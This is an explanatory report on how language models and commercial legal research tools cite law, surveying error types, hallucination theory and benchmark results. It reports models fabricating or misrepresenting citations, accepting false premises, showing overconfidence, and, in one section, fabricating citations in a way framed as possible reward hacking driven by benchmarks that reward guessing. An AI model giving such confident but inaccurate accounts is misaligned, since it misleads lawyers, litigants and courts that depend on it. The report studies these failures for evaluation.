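# Reliability and accountability of language models doing legal research

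## What a legal citation does and how one can be wrong

Legal research means finding the statutes, regulations and court decisions that bear on a legal question. Lawyers use it to advise clients and write court filings, where a statement about the law normally comes with a citation, a short reference to the authority that supports it. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many lawyers and many people representing themselves have handed part of this work to language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text. The models write fluent legal prose with correctly formatted citations, but some of the cited cases do not exist, as happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous. Other citations refer to real cases that hold something different from what the model claims. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks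 the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number grows every year.

### Why legal arguments rest on authority

The United States, like England and Australia, is a common law country, where judges' earlier decisions are themselves a source of law. A judge who faces a question that a higher court has already answered must usually give the same answer. Lawyers call this rule *stare decisis*, Latin for "to stand by things decided". *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, 2025), a handout for Georgetown law students, gives its purpose as consistent and predictable outcomes. When a lawyer cites a case in a brief, the written argument filed with the court, the judge may therefore have to follow that case if it is what the lawyer says it is.

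Whether a judge must follow an earlier case depends on which court decided it. Authority is binding when a court must follow it, and persuasive when a court may consider it but need not. The federal courts have three levels: 94 district courts, which hold trials; 12 regional courts of appeals, each over the district courts in its region, or circuit; and the Supreme Court. (Another court of appeals hears specialised cases, including patent appeals.) A court's decisions bind only the courts below it in the same line of appeal. A district court in Ohio must therefore follow the Sixth Circuit's decisions but not the Fourth Circuit's, though the judge may find the Fourth Circuit's reasoning convincing. A district court's decision binds no other court. Courts of appeals also follow their own earlier decisions unless they have a good reason, beyond disagreement, to depart from them.

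Each state has its own courts, and a court's name does not always show its rank. New York's Court of Appeals is the highest court in the state, while Virginia's is an intermediate court. Federal district and circuit courts do not bind state courts, even those in the same territory.

The only part of a binding decision that later courts must follow is the holding, the ruling on the legal point for which lawyers cite the case. Remarks that were unnecessary to the decision, known as dicta, are persuasive at most, as is a dissent, the separate opinion of a judge who lost the vote.

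An authority can also lose its force when a higher court reverses the decision, a court overrules its own precedent, or a legislature replaces the statute. To find out whether a case is still good law, lawyers use a citator, a service that records how later decisions treated the case. The two best known, KeyCite on the subscription database Westlaw and Shepard's on its rival Lexis, mark cases with coloured symbols. Dixon-Caldwell (2025), in *Understanding KeyCite and Shepard's Symbols on Westlaw and Lexis*, advises that a case without a symbol is still good law. That is a fair working rule but slightly too generous, since both services miss or mislabel some of the later decisions that weakened a case. Lawyers also use citators for research. Jenkins Law Library's *Case Verification* quotes a textbook by Kent Olson on using them to trace a case's earlier history and to follow a doctrine forward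 through the decisions that cite the case.

### The parts of a citation

American lawyers format citations according to the *Bluebook*, the standard guide. Liu and colleagues asked several generations of ChatGPT to draft legal documents. They give this example of a false citation: *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993).

| Part | In the example | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
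| Case name | *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* | The parties or the subject of the case |
| Volume | 995 | The volume of the reporter |
| Reporter | F.2d | The *Federal Reporter*, second series, which prints decisions of the federal courts of appeals |
| First page | 348 | The page on which the decision should begin |
| Pincite | 352–53 | The pages that should support the statement |
| Court | 2d Cir. | The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York |
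| Year | 1993 | The year of the decision |

The volume, court and year match a real decision, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, an appeal over asbestos. *Malcolm* begins on page 346, the page cited in a later New York asbestos ruling, *Borman v A.O. Smith Water Prods. Co* (Jaffe, 2015). On page 348, Judge McLaughlin, who wrote the opinion, begins describing the flood of asbestos suits. The pincite falls in his discussion of whether the claims of 48 workers belonged in one trial. The case has nothing to do with a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges.

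A reader who checks only that the volume and page exist will find a real opinion from the right court and year, and may well stop there. Comparing the case name reveals the error. Liu and colleagues therefore treat verifying a citation as checking each part and confirming that all the parts agree.

Some citations have no volume or page number. Westlaw assigns its own numbers to decisions, such as 2019 WL 1396975. A Canadian citation such as 2025 HRTO 2715 at para. 37 consists of the year, the tribunal (here Ontario's human rights tribunal), a running number and a paragraph.

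### Five kinds of error

Liu and colleagues identified five kinds of error from court decisions that discuss false citations. The errors differ in how much of the source a reader has to read to notice them.

A non-existent citation refers to a case that does not exist. In a federal suit in Nevada, for example, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", but there is no such decision. A search of a good database usually shows whether a case exists, although a gap in the database can make a real case look invented.

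A citation has a mismatched case name when the name belongs to one case and the reference to another, as in the grand jury example. A lawyer suing Colgate-Palmolive in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as a state appellate decision of 27 March 2019, with the number 2019 WL 1396975. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, which a federal court in New York decided a day later. Citations with mismatched names and citations to non-existent cases are both fabricated, because no decision matches the whole citation.

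A wrong pincite gives the wrong page of the right case. Liu and colleagues created one for their tests by changing a genuine reference to page 514 of an opinion to page 511. Human lawyers also make this seemingly trivial mistake, which leaves the judge to search a whole opinion for a sentence that may not be there. When a lawyer gave no pincites at all, one federal court in Ohio warned that it would disregard case citations without them.

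A misquotation puts in quotation marks words that the case does not contain. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software* attributed a sentence about courts' inherent power "to police themselves" to the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), a real case that does not contain it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, reproduces a similar filing that gives a correct reference to a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. The filing's quotation on a lawyer's duty to supervise the preservation of evidence appears nowhere in the opinion, though it is close in spirit to what the judge wrote in that litigation. A misquotation can thus leave the law roughly right, which makes it easy for someone who knows the field to miss.

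The fifth kind of error is misrepresented content, where the case exists but does not support the statement. In a Pennsylvania defamation suit, a defence lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show exactly what the defamatory words were and where they came from, but the opinion contains no ruling on that point. Liu and colleagues consider this the kind most likely to distort the outcome of a case, and only someone who reads the opinion will find it.

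One citation can contain several of these errors at once.

### When a citation supports a claim

A citation can pass all five checks and still mislead the court. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) held that states may not place an "undue burden" on abortion. A brief could name the case correctly, give the right page, quote it word for word and describe its holding faithfully. But the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs* in 2022, so a brief that now cited it as current law would be wrong about federal constitutional law. Checking the citation against CourtListener, the largest free archive of American opinions, would not reveal the error because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the archive has no information on whether a precedent is still good law.

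The list also omits two other errors. One is citing a rule that is good law elsewhere but has no force in the dispute at hand, as when someone offers a California trial court's order as controlling law in a British Columbia housing dispute. The other is quoting a dissent as if it were the court's opinion. Verma shows how easily a reader who checks only the topic can miss this. He changed the pincite of a citation to *United States v. Seckinger*, a Supreme Court decision on government contracts, so that it pointed to the dissent. GPT-5 approved the citation, and its explanation was that the passage reflected the rule in question, which the dissent does not state.

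Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, bring all these errors under a single definition. They ask whether an authority gives "warrant" for a claim, and they answer yes when five conditions hold:

- the authority exists;
- it supports the proposition;
- it applies in the legal context at hand, meaning the jurisdiction, the court and the stage of the case;
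- it is current on the relevant date;
- it has the status that the writer gives it, so that nobody presents a persuasive source as a binding one.

Formally, warrant is a relation *W(c, a, k)* between a claim *c*, an authority *a* and a context *k*. The same sentence with the same citation can be right in one context and wrong in another. Suppose someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The answer "yes", with a citation to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), would be correct if the opponent were a private company, because that rule sets a 30-day deadline for civil appeals. It is wrong here because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when one side is the federal government or one of its agencies. The wrong answer could lead someone on day 31 to give up an appeal that is still open.

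Besides direct support, Taranukhin and Shwartz recognise support by inference (through a definition or a cross-reference, for instance) and partial support, where the source establishes a narrower point than the writer makes. They also accept that a lawyer may ask a court to change the law, and may rely on a dissent to do so, provided that the brief states the current law accurately, presents the change as an argument and discloses the authority against it.

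Some of the failures they list are more in the answer than in the citation. Asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, a model may give reasons even though she joined the majority. It may also give a tenant a filing deadline without knowing where the tenant lives.

### From the model to the signed filing

A language model on its own has no index of cases to consult. It generates a citation as it does any other text, one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before. The result can look like a real citation but refer to a decision that does not exist.

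In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first searches for documents that seem relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer from them. Sellers of legal research products have advertised RAG as a solution to hallucination. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an audit by Varun Magesh and colleagues, quotes LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" legal citations. Even if every cited case exists, that promise doesn't settle whether each case supports the sentence that cites it.

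A research agent is a model that repeatedly searches, reads what it finds and decides on its next step before it answers. It can follow a reference from one case to another, much as a junior lawyer would.

A checking tool extracts the citations from a finished draft, looks each one up and flags those that seem wrong. The simplest tools compare names and numbers with a database. More ambitious ones give a model the cited page and ask whether it supports the statement. Verma found that models doing this task are much better at noticing a wrong case than a wrong page.

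The person who signs a filing, not any of these programs, answers to the court for it, whether that person is a lawyer or a self-represented litigant. According to Verma, lawyers' duty to verify cited authority before filing comes from two of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, 1.1 on competence and 3.3 on candour toward the court.

### Why published error rates differ

Researchers can find very different error rates in the same text, depending on what they count as an error. In a small exercise, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three short answers to each of six legal questions. All 18 answers passed the checks for whether the source existed and whether it was on topic, but five of the six that simply stated a default rule failed the test of warrant. The exercise cannot show how often real models fail, because the researchers designed the questions as traps and wrote the answers themselves.

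Graders who check different things would also reach different results on real model output. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) covers civil law questions for which the correct statutory provision is known. In 371 cases, Google's open model Gemma reached the right answer without citing the right provision, and in 241 of these it cited a different one. A grader who checks only the answer would pass all 371, one who checks only that there is a citation would pass 241, and one who checks that the cited provision is correct would pass none.

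The narrowest definitions of a hallucinated citation give the lowest rates. Liu and colleagues, measuring ChatGPT's own citations, count a citation as hallucinated only if it matches no real case or if the name and the reference disagree. They leave out misquotations and misrepresented holdings, and say that their figure is a lower bound. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports on Chinese law, separately scores whether a reader can find the source (existence), whether the report describes it accurately, with its conditions and exceptions (fidelity), and whether it supports the particular claim (applicability), so a report can do well on existence and badly on applicability.

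The time required probably explains part of the preference for narrow counts. A database lookup takes seconds. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 10 to 20 minutes per question for a first pass at labelling warrant, and another 20 to 40 minutes of legal review for difficult items.

An error rate also depends on whether researchers count citations or documents. If a model gets 2% of its citations wrong, independently of one another, a document with five citations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and a document with twenty has about a 33% chance.

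## Citations written from a model's memory

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, software runs through an enormous collection of text and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next. In post-training, the developers adjust those numbers further so that the model answers questions and follows instructions. The pretraining text includes many court opinions, which are in the public domain, but the finished model contains no file of cases. It has only learned from them which words are likely to follow others.

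### How a false citation takes shape

When a lawyer asks a model without search tools for a federal appeals decision on grand jury subpoenas, the model calculates a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. Software picks one, usually from among the most likely, and the process repeats until the citation is complete.

Most parts of a legal citation follow strong patterns. "F.2d" comes after a volume number, the pincite is a little higher than the first page, and volume 995 of that series goes with 1993. A model learns these patterns from thousands of real citations in its training text, so the citations it invents look professional. But no pattern links a case's name to its page number. Nothing in the title *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* implies that the opinion begins on page 348 rather than page 12 or page 1,204. If the training text contained the right pairing often enough,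 the model gives the right number a high probability. Otherwise, it spreads the probability over many numbers and still picks one, and the printed citation doesn't show how low its probability was.

The false grand jury citation from the experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this account, since only its patterned parts agree with one another.

After producing a case name, the model describes the holding by continuing the text from the lawyer's question and that name. An invented case therefore tends to be exactly on point, which real cases seldom are.

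### Why training leaves these errors in

Even a training text without a single mistake would produce a model that makes them, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. They compare writing true statements with an apparently easier job, telling true statements from false ones, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. Picture a test in which half the items are valid texts, as common or rare as in the training text, and the other half are errors picked evenly from all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. Let *V* be the set of valid texts, *E* the set of plausible errors, and |*V*| and |*E*| their sizes. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as an error otherwise. The result is an inequality:

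error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false. The sorting error is the share of test items that fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The last term, δ (delta), is the gap between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

The proof has two cases, one for each way of sorting an item wrongly. In the first, an error lands above the threshold. Each such error has a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, so if a tenth of all errors land there, they make up at least a tenth of the model's output. In the second, a valid text lands below the threshold. If a tenth of the training text lies there, so does about a tenth of the model's output, give or take δ. Valid texts can make up only a small part of that tenth, at most |*V*|/|*E*| of all output, and errors make up the rest.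 Each kind of mistake concerns only half of the test, so the formula doubles the sorting error.

The two subtracted terms should be small for citations. One is small because each case has only one correct combination of volume and first page, while the second series of the *Federal Reporter* alone has roughly a million wrong ones. Pretraining drives the other, δ, towards zero, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text.

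A model must therefore make errors wherever the training text gives it no way to tell true from false. This is clearest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate on such facts is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, minus small corrections. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

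A case's name and page number are arbitrary in the same sense. A landmark such as *Chambers v. NASCO* recurs in thousands of later opinions, while a trial court ruling that nobody cited may appear once or not at all. The argument therefore predicts that errors will be most common for obscure decisions. It doesn't give an error rate for legal citations, since the theorem assumes that each fact is independent and can be written in only one way.

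It also doesn't make fabrication inevitable. A model that answered "I don't know" whenever it lacked the fact would never fabricate, and post-training could in principle teach this. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to judge their models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer can then expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from abstaining. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points, so the same guess would lose six points on average and abstaining would be better. This account of the incentive is convincing, but how much of the fabrication in legal answers it explains is a separate, empirical question.

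The wording of the request also affects how often models fabricate citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares answers in law, medicine and academic work from models before and after post-training. With neutral prompts, law had the lowest fabrication rate, 17.87%, though this figure leaves out citations that the researchers could not check. When the prompt implied that citations were expected, the rate for law rose above that for academic work and came within a percentage point of that for medicine. Part of the increase came from the number of citations, as legal answers now contained 1.94 on average, against 1.23 in academic answers. Lawyers nearly always want citations, so the higher rate is probably closer to what they would encounter.

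### The first measurements

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic study, *Large Legal Fictions*, on four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each level of the federal courts and ran more than 800,000 queries across 14 tasks, which ranged from saying whether a case exists or who wrote the opinion to stating what the court held. They counted any answer that conflicted with the legal facts as a hallucination, which covers far more than fabricated citations, and they treated a refusal to answer as correct behaviour.

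For nine tasks, the researchers could compare the answers with existing records, and they found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. For the other five, such as stating the central holding, they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but this method misses errors that a model repeats, so it gives only a minimum hallucination rate.

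When given a case name and asked for its citation, without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 was wrong for 62% of Supreme Court cases, 73% of appeals cases and 61% of district court cases. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 failed on practically every case below the Supreme Court. The models did about as well as random guessing when asked whether a court had affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision.

Across the tasks with records, the models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts. Within the Supreme Court, they did much better on the most cited tenth of cases, and better on decisions from the 1950s and 1960s than on very old or very new ones. This is roughly what Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. However, among the courts of appeals, the models did worst on the influential D.C. Circuit, which does not fit that argument. They also overused particular names when asked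 who wrote an opinion. Llama 2 credited far too many opinions to Justice Joseph Story, who served in the early nineteenth century.

Questions with a false premise also caused errors. When the researchers asked about dissents by judges who had not dissented, GPT-4 accepted the premise for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases. When they asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled a precedent that still stood, it gave a year 53% of the time. Llama 2 almost never accepted the false premises, but often because it denied that the real case or judge existed.

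Dahl and colleagues also tested calibration, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the agreement among them as a measure of confidence. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4, the most accurate model, had an average gap of 19 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 6 for PaLM 2 and 42 for Llama 2.

The prompt could affect whether a model declined to quote or invented a quotation. When GPT-3.5 was asked to quote from lower-court opinions with no examples in the prompt, its hallucination rate was zero, most likely because it declined to quote anything. With three worked examples in the prompt, the rate was 100%.

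### Eight generations of ChatGPT

These models are long out of date, and the problem was expected to fade. Liu and colleagues tested this by having eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, draft documents from the same 92 prompts, which were modelled on real filings that courts had flagged for invented citations. Each model was the default in the free version of ChatGPT at the time, so a self-represented litigant would probably have used it. They looked up all of the more than 8,000 resulting citations in CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted only the fabricated ones.

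GPT-3.5 fabricated about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 release of GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001).

The newer models also wrote more citations per document and cited less familiar cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 for one of the GPT-4o models. GPT-4o cited the widest range of cases but had the lowest fabrication rate, so the move to less familiar cases may not explain the later rise in fabrication. Liu and colleagues do not isolate the cause.

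If a model fabricates a share *r* of its citations and the errors are independent, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one fabrication is 1 − (1 − *r*)²⁰.

| Model | Share of citations fabricated | Expected number in a brief with 20 citations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 5 | over 99% |
| Best GPT-4o release | 1.23% | 0.25 | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 1.3 | 74% |

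In practice, errors probably cluster in documents on obscure subjects. An average brief would then be less likely to contain an error than the table suggests, and a brief on a neglected point of law would be more likely to.

### Statutes and cases in 2026

Models released in the second half of 2026 do far better at citing statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models 500 problems from Thai court decisions. In one setting the models had no search tool, and the researchers checked each statute section they cited against a database of 106,041 sections. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, so its true rate of invention on such questions is very likely below 0.05%. Its successor, Fable 5.2, invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692.

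Small open models did worse. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53% of the sections it cited. Training on legal material helped only a little. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a commercial model tuned for law, invented 11.1%, compared with 14.9% for the general model it is based on.

The near-zero rates measure only whether the cited sections exist. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also compared the models' citations with the sections the courts had relied on, scoring them from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. When citing from memory, the commercial models scored between 0.12 and 0.60, so even the best of them often cited real sections that the court had not used or missed ones that it had.

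Statutes are also easier to cite than cases. A code numbers its sections in sequence, so even a random guess within a long code will usually match a real section. A guessed case citation is less likely to exist because its name, volume and page must all match. Of the 19,815 invented citations across the 33 models, only 3,606 cited a nonexistent section of a real law, and the rest cited laws that do not exist.

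Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, compared how often models got precedents and statutes wrong. A law graduate checked every authority in 189 exam answers by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 66.9% were false, meaning that the name or number matched nothing real or the quoted content contradicted the source. Of 2,575 mentions of statutes, 14.8% were false. Given only the question, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 mentioned more authorities than GPT-4o and got a larger share wrong (34.7% of 681, compared with 11.7% of 103).

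Those three models are older than the ones at the top of the Thai ranking, and the gap may since have narrowed. *LegalCiteBench* (May 2026) still found that models had great difficulty recovering exact citations to American cases from memory, so a model that never invents Thai statute sections may still invent Ohio appeals.

High hallucination rates should also be read with caution, because an incomplete database makes real authorities look invented. The first version of *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reported that 13–21% of a legal system's statute citations were hallucinated. All 54 distinct citations flagged for that system named real provisions that were missing from the index. With a fuller index, the fabricated share was at most a fraction of a percent.

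### Differences between places

The error rate also depends on which place's law the question concerns. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit as short scenarios about housing, employment, family law, crime and traffic, with no hint of location. They set each scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and asked three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for an answer, an exact reference to a law, and a summary of that law. Two qualified lawyers compared the summaries with the law.

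| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Major hallucination | 24% | 37% | 46% |

Only 0.5% of answers cited a law that did not exist. The other errors were citations of provisions missing from a real law, or summaries that did not match the cited provision. Some were slight, such as a California answer that gave the right deadline for returning a tenant's deposit but cited the neighbouring subsection. Others were more serious. When asked what happens to a Sydney criminal case if the defendant flees, one model cited a provision on offenders' applications to the Supreme Court about revoked parole.

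Curran and colleagues suggest that models do better where the training text says more about the local law, though they could not check this because they had no access to that text. Their Sydney results support the idea. Answers that cited Australia's national Fair Work Act were wrong 39% of the time, and answers that cited the New South Wales tenancy statute were wrong every time. Population cannot be the whole explanation, since more people live under English law than under Californian law. How a place organizes its law may also matter. The Los Angeles answers drew on 37 different laws, mostly a few large codes, while the London answers drew on 78.

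The researchers asked every question ten times and graded the most frequent answer. The more often the ten answers matched word for word, the less likely the graded answer was to be wrong (rank correlation −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). Someone without a legal database can therefore repeat a question and treat differing answers as a warning sign. But the overconfidence that Dahl and colleagues measured shows that a model can repeat the same mistake ten times, so agreement is weak evidence that a particular answer is correct.

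## Legal research tools that look up documents before answering

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a model with relevant documents so that it does not have to answer from memory alone. If a lawyer asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the software looks up the case and the model takes the year from the record. This should result in far fewer invented citations. But each step between the question and the answer can introduce errors of its own, and many of these involve real cases rather than invented ones.

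### Finding the documents

Court opinions are long, so the software first splits them into passages, called chunks, and builds an index. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 combinations of chunk size, search method and model on 532 questions about Canadian law. Google's Gemini wrote the questions from real decisions, and law students and a paralegal answered them. The chunks ran from 1,024 to 8,192 characters, very roughly from one paragraph to three pages, and the larger ones generally worked better. One likely reason is that a short chunk can contain a lawyer's argument without the sentence that introduces it as an argument or the page where the court rejects it.

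The software then compares the question with the chunks. Keyword methods such as BM25, a formula from the 1990s, give a chunk a high score if it often uses the question's words, with more weight for rare words. Embedding methods use a neural network to turn each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and fetch the chunks whose lists are closest to the question's. In the Canadian tests, BM25's first ten results contained on average 19% of the decisions behind the experts' answers, compared with 46% for the best embedding setup. These figures understate how well the search worked, because several cases can support the same answer. When experts reread the results for 30 questions, they judged some of the decisions counted as wrong to be relevant.

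Both methods measure how closely a passage resembles a question, but a passage can resemble a question without helping to answer it. One of the Canadian questions came from a simulated user whose ex-partner kept entering the house, even after the police had come. Two setups returned a passage from a murder case in which the police had entered the suspect's trailer without permission. Both involve uninvited entry into a home, but the passage is about entry by the police, not by an ex-partner.

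*Hallucination-Free?*, the audit of commercial tools, has similar examples. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real decision in a case brought by William Luther. Another tool, Ask Practical Law AI, was given a bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit after a plane crash, and it retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was really about negligence, which the tool needed to identify before searching.

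### Choosing which documents to use

Many tools fetch more chunks than the model will read and then rank them again. In one design that Zhao and colleagues tested, software fetches four times as many chunks as it needs, and a second model scores each against the question. In another, a model drafts an answer and the software searches again using the draft, and this cycle runs three times. Searching with a draft seems to help people without legal training most, because the draft replaces their everyday words with the terms judges use.

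A good ranking would also consider which court decided a case, and when. Zhao and colleagues largely left both out of their scoring, so their figures do not show how often a system prefers a case from the wrong court. Commercial tools make this mistake. Lexis+ AI reported that the Eleventh Circuit had not settled what an employee must prove in a certain kind of retaliation claim. It cited that court's own recent decision, *Lapham v. Walgreen*, alongside contrary older rulings by lower courts, which must follow *Lapham*.

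LexisNexis has said that its tool runs citations through Shepard's, its citator, which should remove overruled cases. However, the tool can still repeat overruled law that is discussed in a valid case. In a trial run before the audit, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the overruled "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The answer cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which was still good law and had a positive Shepard's symbol, but it took the standard from that case's discussion of *Casey*. In another answer, the tool described a rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as current and cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overruled it.

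### Writing the answer

The model now receives the question and the chosen passages, with an instruction to answer from them, but it can still misread them. Courts often summarise a party's argument in detail before rejecting it, and the summary can look like a ruling. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that a federal appeals court had found a sentencing statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. It also said a court had recognised the property rights of players in the online game Second Life, but the cited passage describes an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant.

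The experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps to separate search errors from writing errors. When the models received passages only from the decisions that the experts had used, between 20% and 25% of their claims had no support in the documents. When the systems had to find the documents themselves, the share rose only to between 23% and 29%, so most of the unsupported claims do not seem to come from the search. Poor searching had a larger effect on agreement with the experts. The share of claims that matched the expert answer fell from 58–63% with the experts' decisions to 42–49% when the systems did the searching, though part of that fall reflects answers based on different but relevant cases.

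Unsupported claims are not always false. The researchers read 25 such claims from the best model in each condition. They classed 58% as hallucinations when the model had the right documents and 40% when it had searched for them. Some of these errors were as small as confusing "shall not" with "may not". The remaining claims included reasonable summaries and background. From this they estimate that the true hallucination rate is between 8% and 29% of claims.

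Legal research tools can also fail when a question contains a false premise, since the documents they find may not contradict it. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) asked systems how the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems accepted the premise and built an answer on it. GPT-5 with a keyword search made at least one unsupported claim in 31% of its answers to false-premise questions about the GDPR written by an outside legal expert, compared with 16% of its answers to general research questions.

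Das and colleagues tested eight combinations of two search methods and four models on 317 questions about the GDPR and a national civil code in French. They count an answer as hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the evidence doesn't support. Hallucination rates ranged from 8% to 48%. The search method alone made a large difference. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 hallucinated in 20% of its answers with the keyword search and 36% with an embedding search.

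The researchers also report that their findings carried over to 142 new questions from the outside expert. The gap between the GPT models and the small open model Llama did carry over in most comparisons, but the hallucination rates did not. GPT-5 with keyword search had a hallucination rate of 8% on the original civil code questions and 34% on the new ones. A single hallucination rate for a legal tool is therefore not very informative unless the test questions resemble those its users ask.

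### Attaching the citations

A tool can attach citations as the model writes or in a separate pass afterwards. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool used a separate pass and left out citations to any case with a red flag, KeyCite's sign that a case is no longer good law on at least one point. They could not confirm this from outside, but it would explain why the tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without a citation.

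One answer correctly described the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing a claim for a remedy such as an injunction also decide related legal claims. The answer then added an exception without a citation. The exception's wording appeared only in a search result below the answer, a Missouri appeals decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue. The error was harder to find because the answer did not cite this flagged case.

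### The Stanford audit

Magesh and colleagues, from Stanford and Yale, tested how often commercial tools make these errors. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before running the test, so that they couldn't choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong.

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Questions from practice bar exams, or about what a case held |
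| Particular to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in a named 1994 case? |

They pasted each question by hand into Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4 without a search tool, and told it to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. That instruction may have raised GPT-4's error rate by discouraging it from expressing uncertainty.

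People with legal training graded every answer on two scales. An answer was correct if it was relevant and contained no factual error, even if it covered only part of the question. A correct answer was grounded if its main statements cited sources that supported them, misgrounded if the cited sources did not support them or did not apply, and ungrounded if the main statements had no citation. The researchers combined the scales into three results:

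- **accurate**: correct and grounded;
- **hallucinated**: incorrect or misgrounded;
- **incomplete**: a refusal, or a correct answer without citations.

This definition of hallucination covers much more than the invented citations that Liu and colleagues counted, and it includes true statements that cite the wrong case.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
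|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions. All three legal tools hallucinated less often, but for two of them this was partly because they answered less often. When Ask Practical Law AI gave a full answer, it was wrong or badly sourced almost half the time (last column). With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points for Lexis+ AI and between six and seven for Westlaw, so the difference between them is very unlikely to be due to chance.

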